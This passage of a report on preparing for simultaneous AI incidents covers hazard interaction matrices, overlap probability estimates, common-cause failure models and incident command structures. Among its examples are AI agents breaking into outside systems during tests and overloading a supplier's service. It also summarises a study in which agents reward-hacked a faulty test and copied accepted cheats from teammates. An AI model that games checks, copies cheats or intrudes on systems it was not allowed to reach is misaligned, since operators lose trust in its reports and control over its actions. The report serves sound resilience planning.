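The typology describes when and where hazards meet, but says less about how one leads to another. Pescaroli and Alexander (2018), in *Understanding Compound, Interconnected, Interacting, and Cascading Risks*, warned that loose use of these four terms causes confusion and duplicated research. A 2026 review by Bahmani, *How hazard-related disruptions become system-wide crises*, restates their distinctions:

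- Compound risk is the concurrence or combination of hazards. Two unrelated server bugs in the same week are an AI counterpart.
- Interacting risk concerns physical cause and effect between hazards, as when an earthquake sets off a landslide. The closest AI counterpart is an agent that breaks into a server, although the mechanism is not physical.
- Interconnected risk arises because linked systems pass disruption along their dependencies. A clinic loses its note-taking tool when the model's host loses power.
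- Cascading risk is the escalation of secondary emergencies until they become the main crisis. The escalation from OpenAI's Artifactory service to Hugging Face is an AI counterpart.

"Compound" is narrower here than in Zscheischler's typology, so a team that borrows from both should write down which meaning it is using.

Bahmani also compared 43 cascading disasters between 1980 and 2025. Their severity depended less on the number of steps in the chain than on which critical functions failed and how the disruption spread through dependent systems. If the same is true of AI, planners should not rank combinations by the number of failures. Two failures that disable the login system responders use for everything could be worse than three that leave it working.

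### Building an interaction matrix

Hazard researchers record these relationships in an interaction matrix, with the first hazard down the side and the second across the top. In *Reviewing and visualizing the interactions of natural hazards* (2014), Gill and Malamud identified 90 interactions among 21 hazards. In *Construction of regional multi-hazard interaction frameworks, with an application to Guatemala* (2020), Gill, Malamud and colleagues filled in a national matrix from published literature, civil-protection bulletins, field observations, interviews and a workshop. They found 50 possible interactions among 19 types of hazard.

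Most risk assessments omit this step. Hochrainer-Stigler, Šakić Trogrlić and colleagues (2023) say in *Toward a framework for systemic multi-hazard and multi-risk assessment and management* that most assessments covering several hazards simply lay single hazards on top of one another. Research on AI can have the same weakness. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) analyses each risk independently, though it acknowledges that several may occur at once.

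Someone planning for AI failures can consider how the first failure might affect the second. The first failure, or the response to it, may cause the second. The first may also hide the second by making it harder to detect or recognise. Hochrainer-Stigler and colleagues describe how storm surges from a tropical cyclone made it harder to detect the tsunami from a volcanic eruption near Tonga in January 2022. The first failure may also worsen the second by making it more likely or more damaging. Or the two may merely coincide, in which case they only compete for responders.

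The matrix below gives the most important relationship for each pair. The word in brackets shows whether that relationship is based on a recorded case, an experiment or judgement.

| First failure | Then misbehaviour | Then misuse | Then compromise | Then outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model misbehaviour | Worsens (recorded) | Hides (judgement) | Causes (recorded) | Causes (recorded) |
| Misuse | Hides (judgement) | Worsens (judgement) | Causes (judgement) | Coincides (judgement) |
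| Infrastructure compromise | Causes (judgement) | Causes (judgement) | Causes (recorded) | Causes (recorded) |
| Provider outage | Causes (experiment) | Coincides (judgement) | Worsens (judgement) | Hides (recorded) |

**Misbehaviour, then compromise.** This cell has the strongest support. Models broke into outside systems during tests at both OpenAI and Anthropic. There may be further cases. The Australian prime minister said that an OpenAI agent infiltrated a public Medicare statistics portal in June (Ortutay, 2026, *A timeline of developments in AI safety*).

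**An agent's misbehaviour can cause an outage.** OpenAI's agents overloaded the company's own Artifactory service in July 2026, and an agent could do the same to an outside supplier.

**A compromise can lead to an outage** if the response takes a service offline, as OpenAI's did with Artifactory. Fear of a compromise can also cause an outage. According to Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, Congress heard that organisations had caused outages that November by rushing out too many patches for flaws that AI had found.

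**Compromise, then compromise or misuse.** *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists a breach at Fireworks, which runs AI models for other companies. The breach also hit Cursor, Notion and Uber. In the same few weeks, Railway and OpenCode lost users' API keys. A thief with a working key can misuse a model while looking like a legitimate customer, though the list includes no such misuse.

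One combination to prepare for is an outage followed by a compromise. Cloudflare filters hostile traffic for many websites. When it failed on 18 November 2025, some customers routed around it to stay online and so lost its protection. Experts told Krebs on Security (2025) that this might have been an impromptu test of those customers' defences. One of them suggested asking afterwards what had been turned off, for how long, and who had approved the emergency changes. A planner could settle those points before the next outage.

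An agent may misbehave during an outage, when its tools stop working properly. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, gave 16 models everyday tasks in simulated apps. In some runs, an action such as a payment returned an error that did not show whether the action had gone through. Agents mishandled the error in up to half of those runs, often by trying again without checking. In 41% of the mishandled runs, the action took effect twice.

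**Outage, then outage.** The Azure and CrowdStrike failures of July 2024 show how one outage can hide another.

**Outage, then misuse.** An outage usually coincides with misuse rather than causing it, and may even reduce it, since nobody can misuse a model that is down. *Hazard interactions and interaction networks* (Gill and Malamud, 2016) includes a category for such cases, in which one hazard impedes another. The benefit may not last if the deployer switches to a fallback with weaker safeguards.

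Each answer suggests a different preparation. If one failure causes another, its playbook should include a check for the second. If one hides another, responders need a separate way to detect the hidden failure. If one worsens another, they need to decide which protections must stay on. If failures only coincide, the response team needs enough staff to handle them together, and how many depends on how often they overlap. Clashes between containment measures need a separate check because the matrix does not cover them.

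Planners should ask several people to fill in the matrix. The supplement to the Guatemalan study, *Regional Interaction Frameworks to Support Multi-Hazard Approaches to Disaster Risk Reduction* (Gill, Malamud and colleagues, 2018), describes a three-hour workshop in which 16 professionals independently drew the interactions they considered relevant. Each person named between 8 and 35, and together they named 86. Only two, earthquakes triggering landslides and storms triggering floods, appeared on everyone's list. An AI company could ask its model, security, operations and legal staff to complete separate copies, then discuss the cells where they differ. They first need to agree on a list of the systems and suppliers involved. *Operationalizing systemic multi-hazard and multi-risk assessment* (2026) makes defining the system and mapping its dependencies the two basic principles of its framework.

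A matrix of pairs will also miss two failures with a common cause, because neither leads to the other. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends distinguishing common causes from propagation when assessing compound harm. The simplest fix is to add a row for each shared supplier, showing which of the four failures it could cause.

### Why separate tests can mislead

Lia and Dipta's experiment also shows what can happen when hazards occur together. Besides the ambiguous error, they planted a message from someone with no authority to change the task, hostile instructions in a record, and a request to alter an app outside the task. They ran the same task with each hazard alone and then with all of them together.

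The models completed 69.5% of tasks on average with no hazards and 31.3% with all of them at once, a loss of 38.2 percentage points. The losses from testing each hazard separately add up to 67.3 points. The combined loss was probably smaller because different hazards often caused the same tasks to fail. Yet up to 18.9% of the failures flagged in the combined runs appeared in none of the matching single-hazard runs.

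Adding up separate tests would therefore have overstated the total loss and still missed some of the ways agents failed. The researchers designed the hazards themselves, and the hazards affected one agent at a time, so the percentages do not carry over to company-wide incidents. Still, the results are a good reason to test at least some combinations directly.

### Planning for capabilities instead

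A planner can also start from what responders must be able to do. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) developed a method for national governments that borrows from defence and homeland security. They argue that plans for one predicted scenario rarely work well in others. For example, an influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but those preparing for it did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19.

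The method still uses scenarios, but only to identify capabilities that are useful across many of them. To avoid a biased selection, the team fixed its sampling axes in advance. It chose four classes of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological threats and AI-enabled cyber threats. Each class had three yes-or-no axes, giving eight combinations. The cyber axes, for example, were whether someone intended the outcome, whether access to the capability was concentrated or widespread, and whether the AI acted autonomously or needed human approval. For loss of control, they were concentration, whether the harm was tangible, and whether AI had begun to improve itself. The team looked for a scenario to fit each combination and preferred more severe scenarios when several fit.

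A capability is a function paired with a target, such as "contain" and "deployed models". Raters put each one through three yes-or-no gates for every scenario:

- Applicable: does the scenario create a need for it?
- Deployable: could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Necessary: would the response fail without it, because there is no realistic substitute?

They then score its effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales. A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings, depending on what it values.

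| Decision rule | When a capability counts in a scenario |
|---|---|
| No-regret | It applies, is at least partly effective and has no severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | It changes the course of the crisis and has no severe side effects |
| Do-no-harm | It is at least partly effective and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | It is at least partly effective and has no substitute |
| Worst-case | It passes the load-bearing test in a scenario that threatens human survival |

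In the pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. If that result holds, a government could start on coordination before deciding how much risk to accept. The order changed under the decisive-only rule, because coordination was useful in many crises but rarely stopped one by itself. Mobilising institutions counted in only 4% of scenarios under that rule, while containing deployed models counted in 32%, the highest share.

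Some loss-of-control scenarios needed up to 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that one missing capability could defeat the whole response, even if a government had most of the others. Few capabilities were indispensable in biological scenarios. Existing institutions could also improvise more of the response to biological and cyber crises than to loss of control.

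These results are provisional. The team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did so itself instead of asking a large panel of experts. It calls the evidence underpowered and does not hold strongly to the rankings. "Up to 12" is the highest count for any scenario, not a typical one. That maximum could rise once someone rates the other 52, or fall if other raters found substitutes.

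A more basic gap for simultaneous incidents is that the method records what a government must be able to do, but not how many times it can do it at once. Mengesha and colleagues call this number capacity and leave it for future work. Their raters also assume that when one capability has done its part, whatever takes over from it is available. For example, they assume the team that restores a service is always ready when containment ends, but in simultaneous incidents that team may be working on another incident.

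A company could adapt the method by adding a question about capacity. Suppose the travel company lists "revoke an agent's credentials" as a capability, which is useful against misbehaviour, misuse and compromise, but not against an outage. The planner would then ask whether staff could revoke two agents' credentials in the same hour, and whether they could do it if the login system were down.

### Where the natural-hazard analogy fails

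Typologies and matrices built for natural hazards do not have to account for an attacker, who can wait until responders are busy. For example, when a company leaves a protective service during an outage, the change may be visible in public internet records, which an attacker can use to decide when to strike. Planners should therefore hesitate to write "coincides" when the second failure is misuse or a compromise. Bahmani's review does not address this problem, because it excluded sabotage, terrorism and other intentional events. However, some combinations are easier to foresee because attackers are more likely to strike when a company is obviously weak, so companies can watch more closely at those times.

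Software faults also spread differently from natural disasters. A flood moves down a river and an El Niño develops over months, but a bad file can reach computers worldwide almost at once. Sutherland (2025), in *Security Leaders Respond to Cloudfare Outage*, quotes a security executive who blames the Cloudflare failure on a single automatically generated configuration file. The outage affected ChatGPT, X and local government websites. Distance usually limits a natural disaster, but it gives little protection when two offices run the same software. However, engineers, unlike flood defenders, can release changes in stages and copy a repair as quickly as the fault.

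The shortage of records is harder to overcome. Bevacqua, De Michele and colleagues, in *Guidelines for Studying Diverse Types of Compound Weather and Climate Events* (2021), used weather data from 1981 to 2018 to check whether spring conditions helped predict summer damage to vegetation, and found that they did for crops but not for forests. The chance of extremely poor crop growth in a dry summer was 10% after a spring with typical sunshine and 30% after an exceptionally sunny spring, which tends to dry the soil.

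Nobody can make a comparable calculation for AI incidents. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) collected 150 incidents in systems with several AI components, but the 53 from companies cover only 2024 and 2025. It also left out cloud outages and other external causes unless the system's design had made them worse, so it has little data on combinations that begin with a provider's failure. Older records also quickly become less useful, because a new model may fail differently from the last.

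Simulation can fill part of the gap. Even with decades of data, climate scientists see too few rare combinations, so *Advancing research on compound weather and climate events* (Bevacqua, Suarez-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2023) studies them with large sets of simulated weather. Lia and Dipta's 202,290 test runs are a small AI equivalent. Such tests can show what happens when failures combine, but not how often that will happen.

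The analogy is therefore safer for finding combinations than for estimating their probability. A plausible mechanism is enough to add a combination to the matrix, but AI companies do not yet have the data to estimate how likely it is.

### A few detailed plans or general capabilities

The case for detailed plans is that responders need to know who does what, and in which order. An engineer can't learn from a list of capabilities whether to restore the agent or replace the stolen key first. Some combinations, such as a misbehaving agent breaking into outside systems, have also happened often enough to justify detailed plans.

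Supporters of general capabilities can reply that recent events are a poor guide. Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of the 15 US national planning scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities drawn from them. An AI company that planned only for agents escaping from tests could make the same mistake. *Adaptation to compound climate risks*, a global review, adds that even good maps of interacting risks will not rule out surprises, so societies also need warning systems and the ability to respond.

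A company can easily overestimate its general capabilities. It may believe it can isolate any system, for example, when only one engineer has the password and two systems could need isolating at once. The 12-of-13 result also suggests that buying capabilities one at a time may achieve little against the worst crises. Advocates can answer that most of the cases recorded so far called for the same skills, such as revoking credentials, preserving logs and reaching a supplier's engineers. These skills would be worth having even if every detailed scenario proved wrong.

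On present evidence, most of the effort should go into general capabilities, with a few pairs of failures planned in detail to test whether those capabilities work together. For the travel company, sensible pairs would be an outage followed by a compromise, because its workaround for the outage could expose it to attack, and an outage followed by misbehaviour, because its agent could issue the same refund twice. A developer should add misbehaviour followed by a compromise, and stolen keys followed by misuse. Each should decide in advance what will trigger a review of its list, such as a new model, a new supplier or another company's disclosure. The US planning scenarios from the mid-2000s kept shaping preparations long after the threats had changed, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

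## Estimating how often incidents will overlap

AI companies can roughly estimate how often any two incidents will overlap, although they cannot yet say how likely a particular combination is. The estimate requires only the number of serious incidents a company has in a year and how long each one occupies the response team, both of which can be taken from the company's own log.

### If incidents are unrelated

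The simplest estimate assumes that incidents arrive at random, that none makes another more likely, and that staff start work on each one immediately. If an average of λ incidents arrive per day and each lasts exactly D days, the incidents open today are those that began in the last D days. On average there are λD of them, a quantity usually written ρ. The number open at any moment follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent random events. The same result holds when durations vary, with D as the average duration.

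Under that distribution, the chance that nothing is open is e^(−ρ), and the chance that exactly one incident is open is ρe^(−ρ). Subtracting both from 1 gives the chance of an overlap:

P(two or more open) = 1 − e^(−ρ)(1 + ρ)

A hypothetical company has 24 serious incidents a year, each lasting five days, so its ρ is 24 × 5 ÷ 365, or about 0.33. Two or more incidents are open 4.4% of the time, which is about 16 days a year, in five or six periods of just under three days. When a new incident starts, the chance that another is already open is 1 − e^(−ρ), or 28%, so this would happen to about seven of the 24.

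While ρ is small, the chance of an overlap is roughly ρ²/2, so doubling the duration of incidents nearly quadruples it. In the table, the company still has 24 incidents a year.

| Average duration | ρ | Days a year with two or more open | Chance that another is open when one starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.07 | Less than 1 | 6% |
| 5 days | 0.33 | 16 | 28% |
| 10 days | 0.66 | 52 | 48% |
| 15 days | 0.99 | 95 | 63% |
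| 30 days | 1.97 | 214 | 86% |

NIST's guide says that recovery from cybersecurity incidents now often takes weeks or months, so the lower rows may be the realistic ones for many companies.

Duration is also the harder number to estimate, partly because a fault can be active long before anyone works on it. In the 150 incidents that *Compound AI System Reliability* collected, staff took an average of 12 minutes to detect a crash but 4.2 days to detect a silent failure, in which the system kept producing plausible but wrong output. If all 24 of the company's incidents went unnoticed for 4.2 days before the five days of work began, two or more faults would be active on about 45 days a year, but staff would be working on more than one at once on only 16 of those days. The five days of work are the right duration to use for staffing, while estimates of how often symptoms will be mixed together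 need to include the time before detection.

Averages from ordinary cloud services are a poor substitute for a company's own averages. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), which examined incidents at Microsoft, found that time to mitigation differed greatly between language-model services and other cloud services.

Incident durations can vary widely from month to month, even at one provider. Pingoru's *OpenAI Outage History* (2026), an independent copy of OpenAI's status log, counts 36 incidents in July 2026 and 40 in September. At least one incident was open for 60% of the hours in July, but only 17% in September. By the Poisson formula, those shares imply about 175 hours of overlap in July and 11 in September. A planner should therefore calculate the overlap for a good month and a bad one instead of relying on the annual average.

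### Why real incidents cluster

The baseline is probably too low for most companies, because AI incidents often have something in common.

Shared suppliers are the most obvious link between incidents. In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) compiled a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 AI and infrastructure providers. When companies that build models gave a cause for a disruption affecting developers, they named a cloud supplier in 27% of cases, a deployment or configuration change in 20% and overload in 19%. The evidence for these shares is thin because 95% of the vendors' status reports included no cause.

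Staff can also have to handle a supplier's failure and their own incidents at the same time. On 12 November 2026, a Microsoft 365 failure broke the mail, calendar and search tools that connect to Claude. Before that disruption ended the next day, Anthropic (2026) recorded two more incidents, one affecting logins and the other affecting several products.

Products that share code, servers or model weights can fail together. On 5 June 2026, a single incident hit five Claude models, which recovered one by one over more than two hours, according to Anthropic (2026).

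Product launches may bring several problems at once, because new code arrives as demand rises. tianpan.co's *The Provider Reliability Trap* (2026), a post on a personal blog, cites OpenAI's launch of image generation in March 2025, which coincided with strained infrastructure and then outages. The post's examples make this explanation plausible, but it does not compare launches with ordinary weeks.

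The arrival rate also changes over time. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) found strong weekly and monthly patterns in failures at OpenAI and Anthropic up to August 2024. If incidents concentrate in busy periods, more of them will overlap than if they were spread evenly over the year.

IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026) reports that four major AI apps had a combined six high-disruption days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. A day counted as high-disruption when user complaints about a service exceeded ten times its median. Complaints also rise with the number of users, so the increase may overstate how much reliability fell. Even so, a planner should use recent months to estimate λ.

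Attackers create a different kind of dependence between incidents, because they can wait until a company is distracted by one before starting another. If the invented company's incident rate doubled whenever an incident was already open, it would have two or more open on about 34 days a year instead of 16. Nobody has measured the real effect, so a planner can only try several values for the increase.

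### Adding a common cause

Reliability engineers have models for failures that share a cause. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) describes a common-cause failure as one in which two or more components fail concurrently through a shared cause and a coupling mechanism. For two AI products, the cause might be a bad update, and the coupling mechanism might be the model they both use.

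The simplest approach is the beta-factor model. It divides a component's total probability of failure, Q, into an independent part and a shared part:

Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

Here β is the fraction of failures that come from a shared cause. According to a handbook from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the model assumes that a shared cause disables every component in the group at once, so it leaves out cases where only some fail. The handbook suggests using the model when information on shared causes is limited, as it is for AI.

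Suppose that one in ten of the company's 24 incidents comes with a second that starts at the same time and also lasts five days. On a given day, the company avoids an overlap only if no linked pair is open and at most one unpaired incident is open. The probability of this is e^(−ρ)(1 + 0.9ρ), where ρ is still 0.33. The number of days with two or more incidents open rises from 16 a year to about 25.

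Only part of the increase comes from having more incidents. If the extra 2.4 a year had arrived independently, the total would have been about 19 days. The other six days come from incidents arriving in pairs.

In this example, β is about 18%, because both incidents in a pair count as shared failures, and 4.8 of the year's 26.4 incidents are in pairs. Using 10% for β in the formula would underestimate the number of pairs.

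Common causes increase overlap proportionally more for companies with few incidents. If a company had six independent incidents a year, they would overlap on just over one day. If one in ten came with a second incident from the same cause, there would be overlap on almost four days. A small company therefore can't assume that having few incidents protects it from simultaneous ones.

A company with better records can use the alpha-factor model, which the NRC uses in its risk models of nuclear plants. The company counts the events in which exactly one, two, three or more components failed and divides each count by the total. If a log of 40 events contained 36 single failures, three pairs and one triple, the shares would be 90%, 7.5% and 2.5%. Unlike the beta-factor model, this one allows a shared cause to affect only part of the group.

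### Misbehaviour that spreads between agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether agents working on separate tasks misbehave independently when they can see one another's work. The misbehaviour studied was reward hacking, which means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task properly.

The study consisted of 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade code written to fit particular tests, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it used forbidden code to make the faulty test pass.

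Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams of four or 16 with a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic check labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents whose record contained an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

Vaid then changed one feature of the record at a time. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. The rejected cheats still gave later agents a working method, and 34% of the agents who saw a cheat in the record cheated.

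To test how far cheating could spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and let each agent see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On another, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

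Cheating also depended on the model. Every OpenAI model in the study cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 of its cases. All the tasks were programming problems with one bad test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results do not measure how often such an episode would begin in a working company.

The difference between the 7% and 94% cheating rates is a strong reason not to count agents separately. Sixteen independent agents would produce about one cheat at the 7% rate, but 16 agents that had all seen an accepted cheat would produce about 15 at the 94% rate. A planner should treat agents that share a record, code repository or memory as one group with a common cause, and assume a high β unless tests of the particular model suggest otherwise.

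Some of Vaid's results also bear on how long such an incident might last. A warning in the team's chat worked much better before a cheat was accepted. With the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat they saw had no label, compared with 82% when the record called it accepted. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on their next problem at a rate of 70%, compared with 32% for the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Replacing affected agents may therefore shorten the incident, although Vaid did not test this as a response.

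### Comparing the baseline with status pages

Public status logs allow a limited check of the formula. The table applies it to three two-week periods at Anthropic and 17 days at OpenAI, all in 2026. The times come from Anthropic's logs and Pingoru's copy of OpenAI's logs. Where a provider says when the impact began and ended, the count uses those times instead of the times of its posts.

| Provider and dates | ρ | Expected hours with two or more open | Observed hours |
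|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 27 May to 9 June | 0.09 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Anthropic, 12 to 25 August | 0.07 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI, 1 to 17 September | 0.22 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| Anthropic, 3 to 16 November | 0.32 | 13.8 | 10.5 |

None of the four periods has more overlap than chance would produce. This is mildly reassuring about the formula, but the samples are small and a few long incidents dominate them. For example, a fault with Apple sign-in lasted 66 hours in November and accounted for more than half of the overlap. It mainly affected new accounts, and many companies would not have counted it as serious.

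The way providers write their logs can also hide clustering. The June fault in five Claude models appears as one incident, so a count of overlapping incidents misses it. Anthropic also combined separate bugs in one 2025 entry on output quality, and described them about a month after the first began. Duplicate entries have the opposite effect and exaggerate clustering. Wu found that the Chinese developer Moonshot had opened 35 hourly tickets for a single outage in July 2026.

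Logs can also be late or incomplete. Chu and colleagues report that user complaints about a ChatGPT outage in April 2024 rose about half an hour before the official start time in OpenAI's log. They also note that some outages have no incident report. Anthropic (2026) recorded a certificate fault that made its status page unreachable for about three hours on 14 August. The uptime percentages on status pages are even less useful for a single customer. OpenAI (2026) warns that its figures combine all subscription tiers, models and error types.

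Overlaps between providers are harder to interpret. On 3 September 2026, outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok overlapped for more than an hour, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (Tauschek, 2026) adds that outside monitors detected failures in Google's Gemini API that Google did not post on its status page. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that the providers had not identified a common cause.

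Chance could explain the coincidence. From January 2025 to October 2026, Wu's registry records 838 hours of disruption for developers at Anthropic, 887 at OpenAI and 234 at Grok's developer, xAI. If the disruptions were independent of one another, all three companies would have had trouble at once for about 40 minutes in total. One overlap of an hour or so is therefore weak evidence of a shared cause.

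The biggest gap in status pages is that they include almost nothing about misuse, compromise or most model misbehaviour. They mainly record outages and errors, so they can't be used to measure how often different kinds of failure overlap. To measure that, a company needs its own log of the start time, end time and suspected cause of every incident.

### Finding the role that runs out first

A company runs out of particular specialists, often while other responders are free. The planner should therefore list the roles each type of incident needs, estimate how long it needs them, and apply the formula to each role separately.

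The table does this for the invented company. A role is short-handed when more incidents need it than there are people to fill it, assuming nobody works on two incidents at once.

| Role | Incidents a year that need it | Days needed for each | People available | Days a year short-handed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident commander | 24 | 5 | 3 | Less than 1 |
| Model specialist | 12 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
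| Security investigator | 10 | 4 | 2 | Less than 1 |
| Lawyer | 24 | 3 | 1 | 6 |

Although the model specialist has rarer skills, the company would run short of legal help sooner, because every incident needs a lawyer. If one incident in ten brings a second that also needs legal advice, the company would have too few lawyers on about 12 days a year instead of six. Training a second lawyer would reduce that to between one and two days. The company would hardly ever need a fourth incident commander.

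These figures are optimistic. They assume the lawyer is always at work, but 25 days of leave without cover would add about four short-handed days. An incident that runs through the night also needs more than one person in each role. Shortages make further overlaps more likely, because an incident that waits for a specialist stays open longer, which raises ρ.

The estimate is still useful for comparing remedies. The company could train a deputy, prepare notices in advance so that each incident takes less of a lawyer's time, or keep an outside firm on retainer. Before retaining a firm, it should ask how many of the firm's other clients use the same AI provider, since one failure at that provider could make them all need the firm's lawyers in the same week.

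## Running several incidents at once: command, priorities and reporting

A second trained lawyer or engineer helps only if somebody decides which incident they work on. In a single incident, the commander decides. When several are open, each commander may have a good reason to ask for the same engineer, and a plan written for one incident names nobody with the authority to refuse a commander's request. The company has to decide how many incidents it has before anyone can settle these competing requests.

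### One incident or several

Many people mistook the Azure and CrowdStrike failures of July 2024 for a single outage. OpenAI made the opposite mistake with the signs of its agents' misconduct in 2026, which it handled as separate matters.

Wrongly separating incidents is easier to correct than wrongly merging them, provided someone keeps comparing the records. A sensible default is therefore to open a separate record for each set of symptoms and link any records that share a system, model, credential or start date. Linked incidents keep their own commanders, but the teams write in one log and the commanders attend the same reviews.

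Responders should merge two linked incidents when one plan would work better than two. This is likely if one repair will end both incidents, if the same intruder or agent is behind them, or if the two teams keep needing to change the same system. Similar symptoms alone don't justify a merger. For example, Anthropic's three server bugs of 2025 all degraded the same model's answers, but each needed its own fix. Responders should split an incident when a repair leaves some reports unexplained, or when one part needs weeks of work while another is still spreading.

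When a team merges two incidents, one commander takes over and the other stands down, and they record the handover and its time in writing. The team keeps both original start times and files the evidence for each incident under its old number, in case it has to separate them again. Merging the records internally does not restart any legal deadline.

Advice from disaster management seems to conflict on whether to treat overlapping incidents separately. *All at Once* (Berry, 2025), an article for US emergency managers, recommends keeping each incident's operations, logistics, finance and planning separate, and giving each incident its own charge code so that its commander knows its daily and total cost. But residents and officials told the committee behind the National Academies' *Compounding Disasters in Gulf Coast Communities 2020-2021* (2024) that when recoveries overlapped, they could not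 separate the damage from one disaster from the damage from the next. The committee recommends planning recovery around an "epoch" instead of an "event".

A company can follow both pieces of advice by handling incidents separately during the response and reviewing them together afterwards. Someone who used Claude Code in the spring of 2026 experienced one long decline, no matter how many incident records Anthropic kept.

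### Area command, unified command or one commander

The Incident Command System (ICS) is the standard way for US emergency services to organise a response. Firefighting agencies developed it in the 1970s, after crews from different agencies had struggled to work together on California wildfires. Many software companies have since borrowed from it. One incident commander sets the objectives, and sections for operations, planning, logistics and finance report to the commander. A written action plan covers the next period of work, often 12 or 24 hours.

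ICS uses unified command when several organisations have authority over one incident. Their commanders agree on one set of objectives and one plan, which a single operations chief carries out, but each organisation keeps its legal authority. Unified command would have suited OpenAI and Hugging Face once they realised they were investigating the same intruder, because neither company could give orders to the other's staff.

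An area command oversees several incidents that each have their own commander. The area commander ranks the incidents, divides scarce people and equipment among them, and checks that the plan for one does not obstruct another. An area command has no operations section, because the incident commanders still direct the work on their own incidents. If the incidents involve several organisations, their leaders can run the area command jointly, which is called unified area command. Berry suggests this arrangement for simultaneous incidents.

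A company can also put one person in charge of all the incidents. This avoids contradictory orders and arguments over engineers, and it works well for two small incidents, but one person's attention is limited. ICS guidance recommends that a supervisor oversee about five people, but three incidents with an engineer, an investigator, a lawyer and a press officer on each would give the commander 12. The most dramatic incident would probably also get more of the commander's time than it deserved.

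| Arrangement | When it suits | Who ranks the incidents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One commander for everything | Two small or closely linked incidents | The commander | Runs out of attention |
| Area command | Several incidents that need the same people or systems | An area commander who runs none of them | Adds a layer of management |
| Unified command | One incident that crosses organisations | Nobody, as there is only one | Partners must agree before they act |

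A reasonable time to appoint an area commander is when a second incident needs a person or system that the first is already using. The area commander must be senior enough to remove an engineer from a team against its commander's wishes, and should also take over authority for any system that two incidents share. Otherwise, under CoSAI's matrix, two commanders working on the same model would both have the final say on taking it offline.

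### What disaster responders reported

The closest evidence on how such arrangements work in practice comes from *Multiple Simultaneous Disasters as a Complex Challenge to Disaster Management* (Shultz and Son, 2025). Shultz and Son interviewed nine highly experienced professionals who had responded to simultaneous disasters in the United States over the past three decades, and analysed the transcripts with a method for examining closely how a few people understand their own experience.

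The responders described seven problems. They lacked people and technical resources, and found it hard to allocate what they had. There was no unified command, and teams integrated the Incident Command System (ICS) poorly. Rules and procedures were incompatible between jurisdictions, terms were inconsistent, and some people hoarded information. Only the first problem is a shortage, so hiring more staff would not have solved most of them.

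To cope, the responders used mutual aid, in which neighbouring authorities lend each other staff and equipment, and accepted resources from civilians. They also adapted the command structure as they went, held team meetings, used advanced information technology, and relied on liaison officers to connect teams from different organisations.

Nine interviews are enough to show that these problems occur, but not how common they are or which remedy helped most. The information-sharing problems resemble those OpenAI had in 2026.

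According to *Two-stage stochastic formulation for relief operations with multiple agencies in simultaneous disasters*, authorities usually handle simultaneous disasters by extending arrangements made for single ones, and poor management then causes delays and duplicated effort. The paper also favours a central coordinator who sends each disaster only the agencies it needs. This reduces "convergence", the arrival of too many responders in one place. In a software company, convergence might mean that 40 people join a call about a visible outage while nobody investigates a stolen key.

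### Responding to one incident while recovering from another

Incidents often overlap because a new one starts before the previous one is finished. Berry's term for handling this is multi-incident simultaneous response and recovery. Florida had to do it in October 2024, when Hurricane Milton struck 13 days after Hurricane Helene. An organisation that has started recovering from one event while still responding to it will be in the same position if another incident occurs.

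Berry mainly advises giving response and recovery to different people. A finance chief handling two active responses, for example, may miss deadlines for claiming federal recovery money. Berry also recommends that recovery staff keep full or even longer hours as the response winds down, because their work grows then. Giving them their own room frees seats in the operations centre for the next emergency. Berry is a practitioner who has supported 35 incidents, and no study has measured the effect of these recommendations.

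A software company makes the equivalent mistake when it moves everybody to the new incident as soon as the old one is contained. Somebody still has to find the permanent fix, remove the temporary workarounds and write the review. The National Academies found that communities often identify lessons after a disaster but rarely put them into formal procedures before the next one.

### What carries over to a software company

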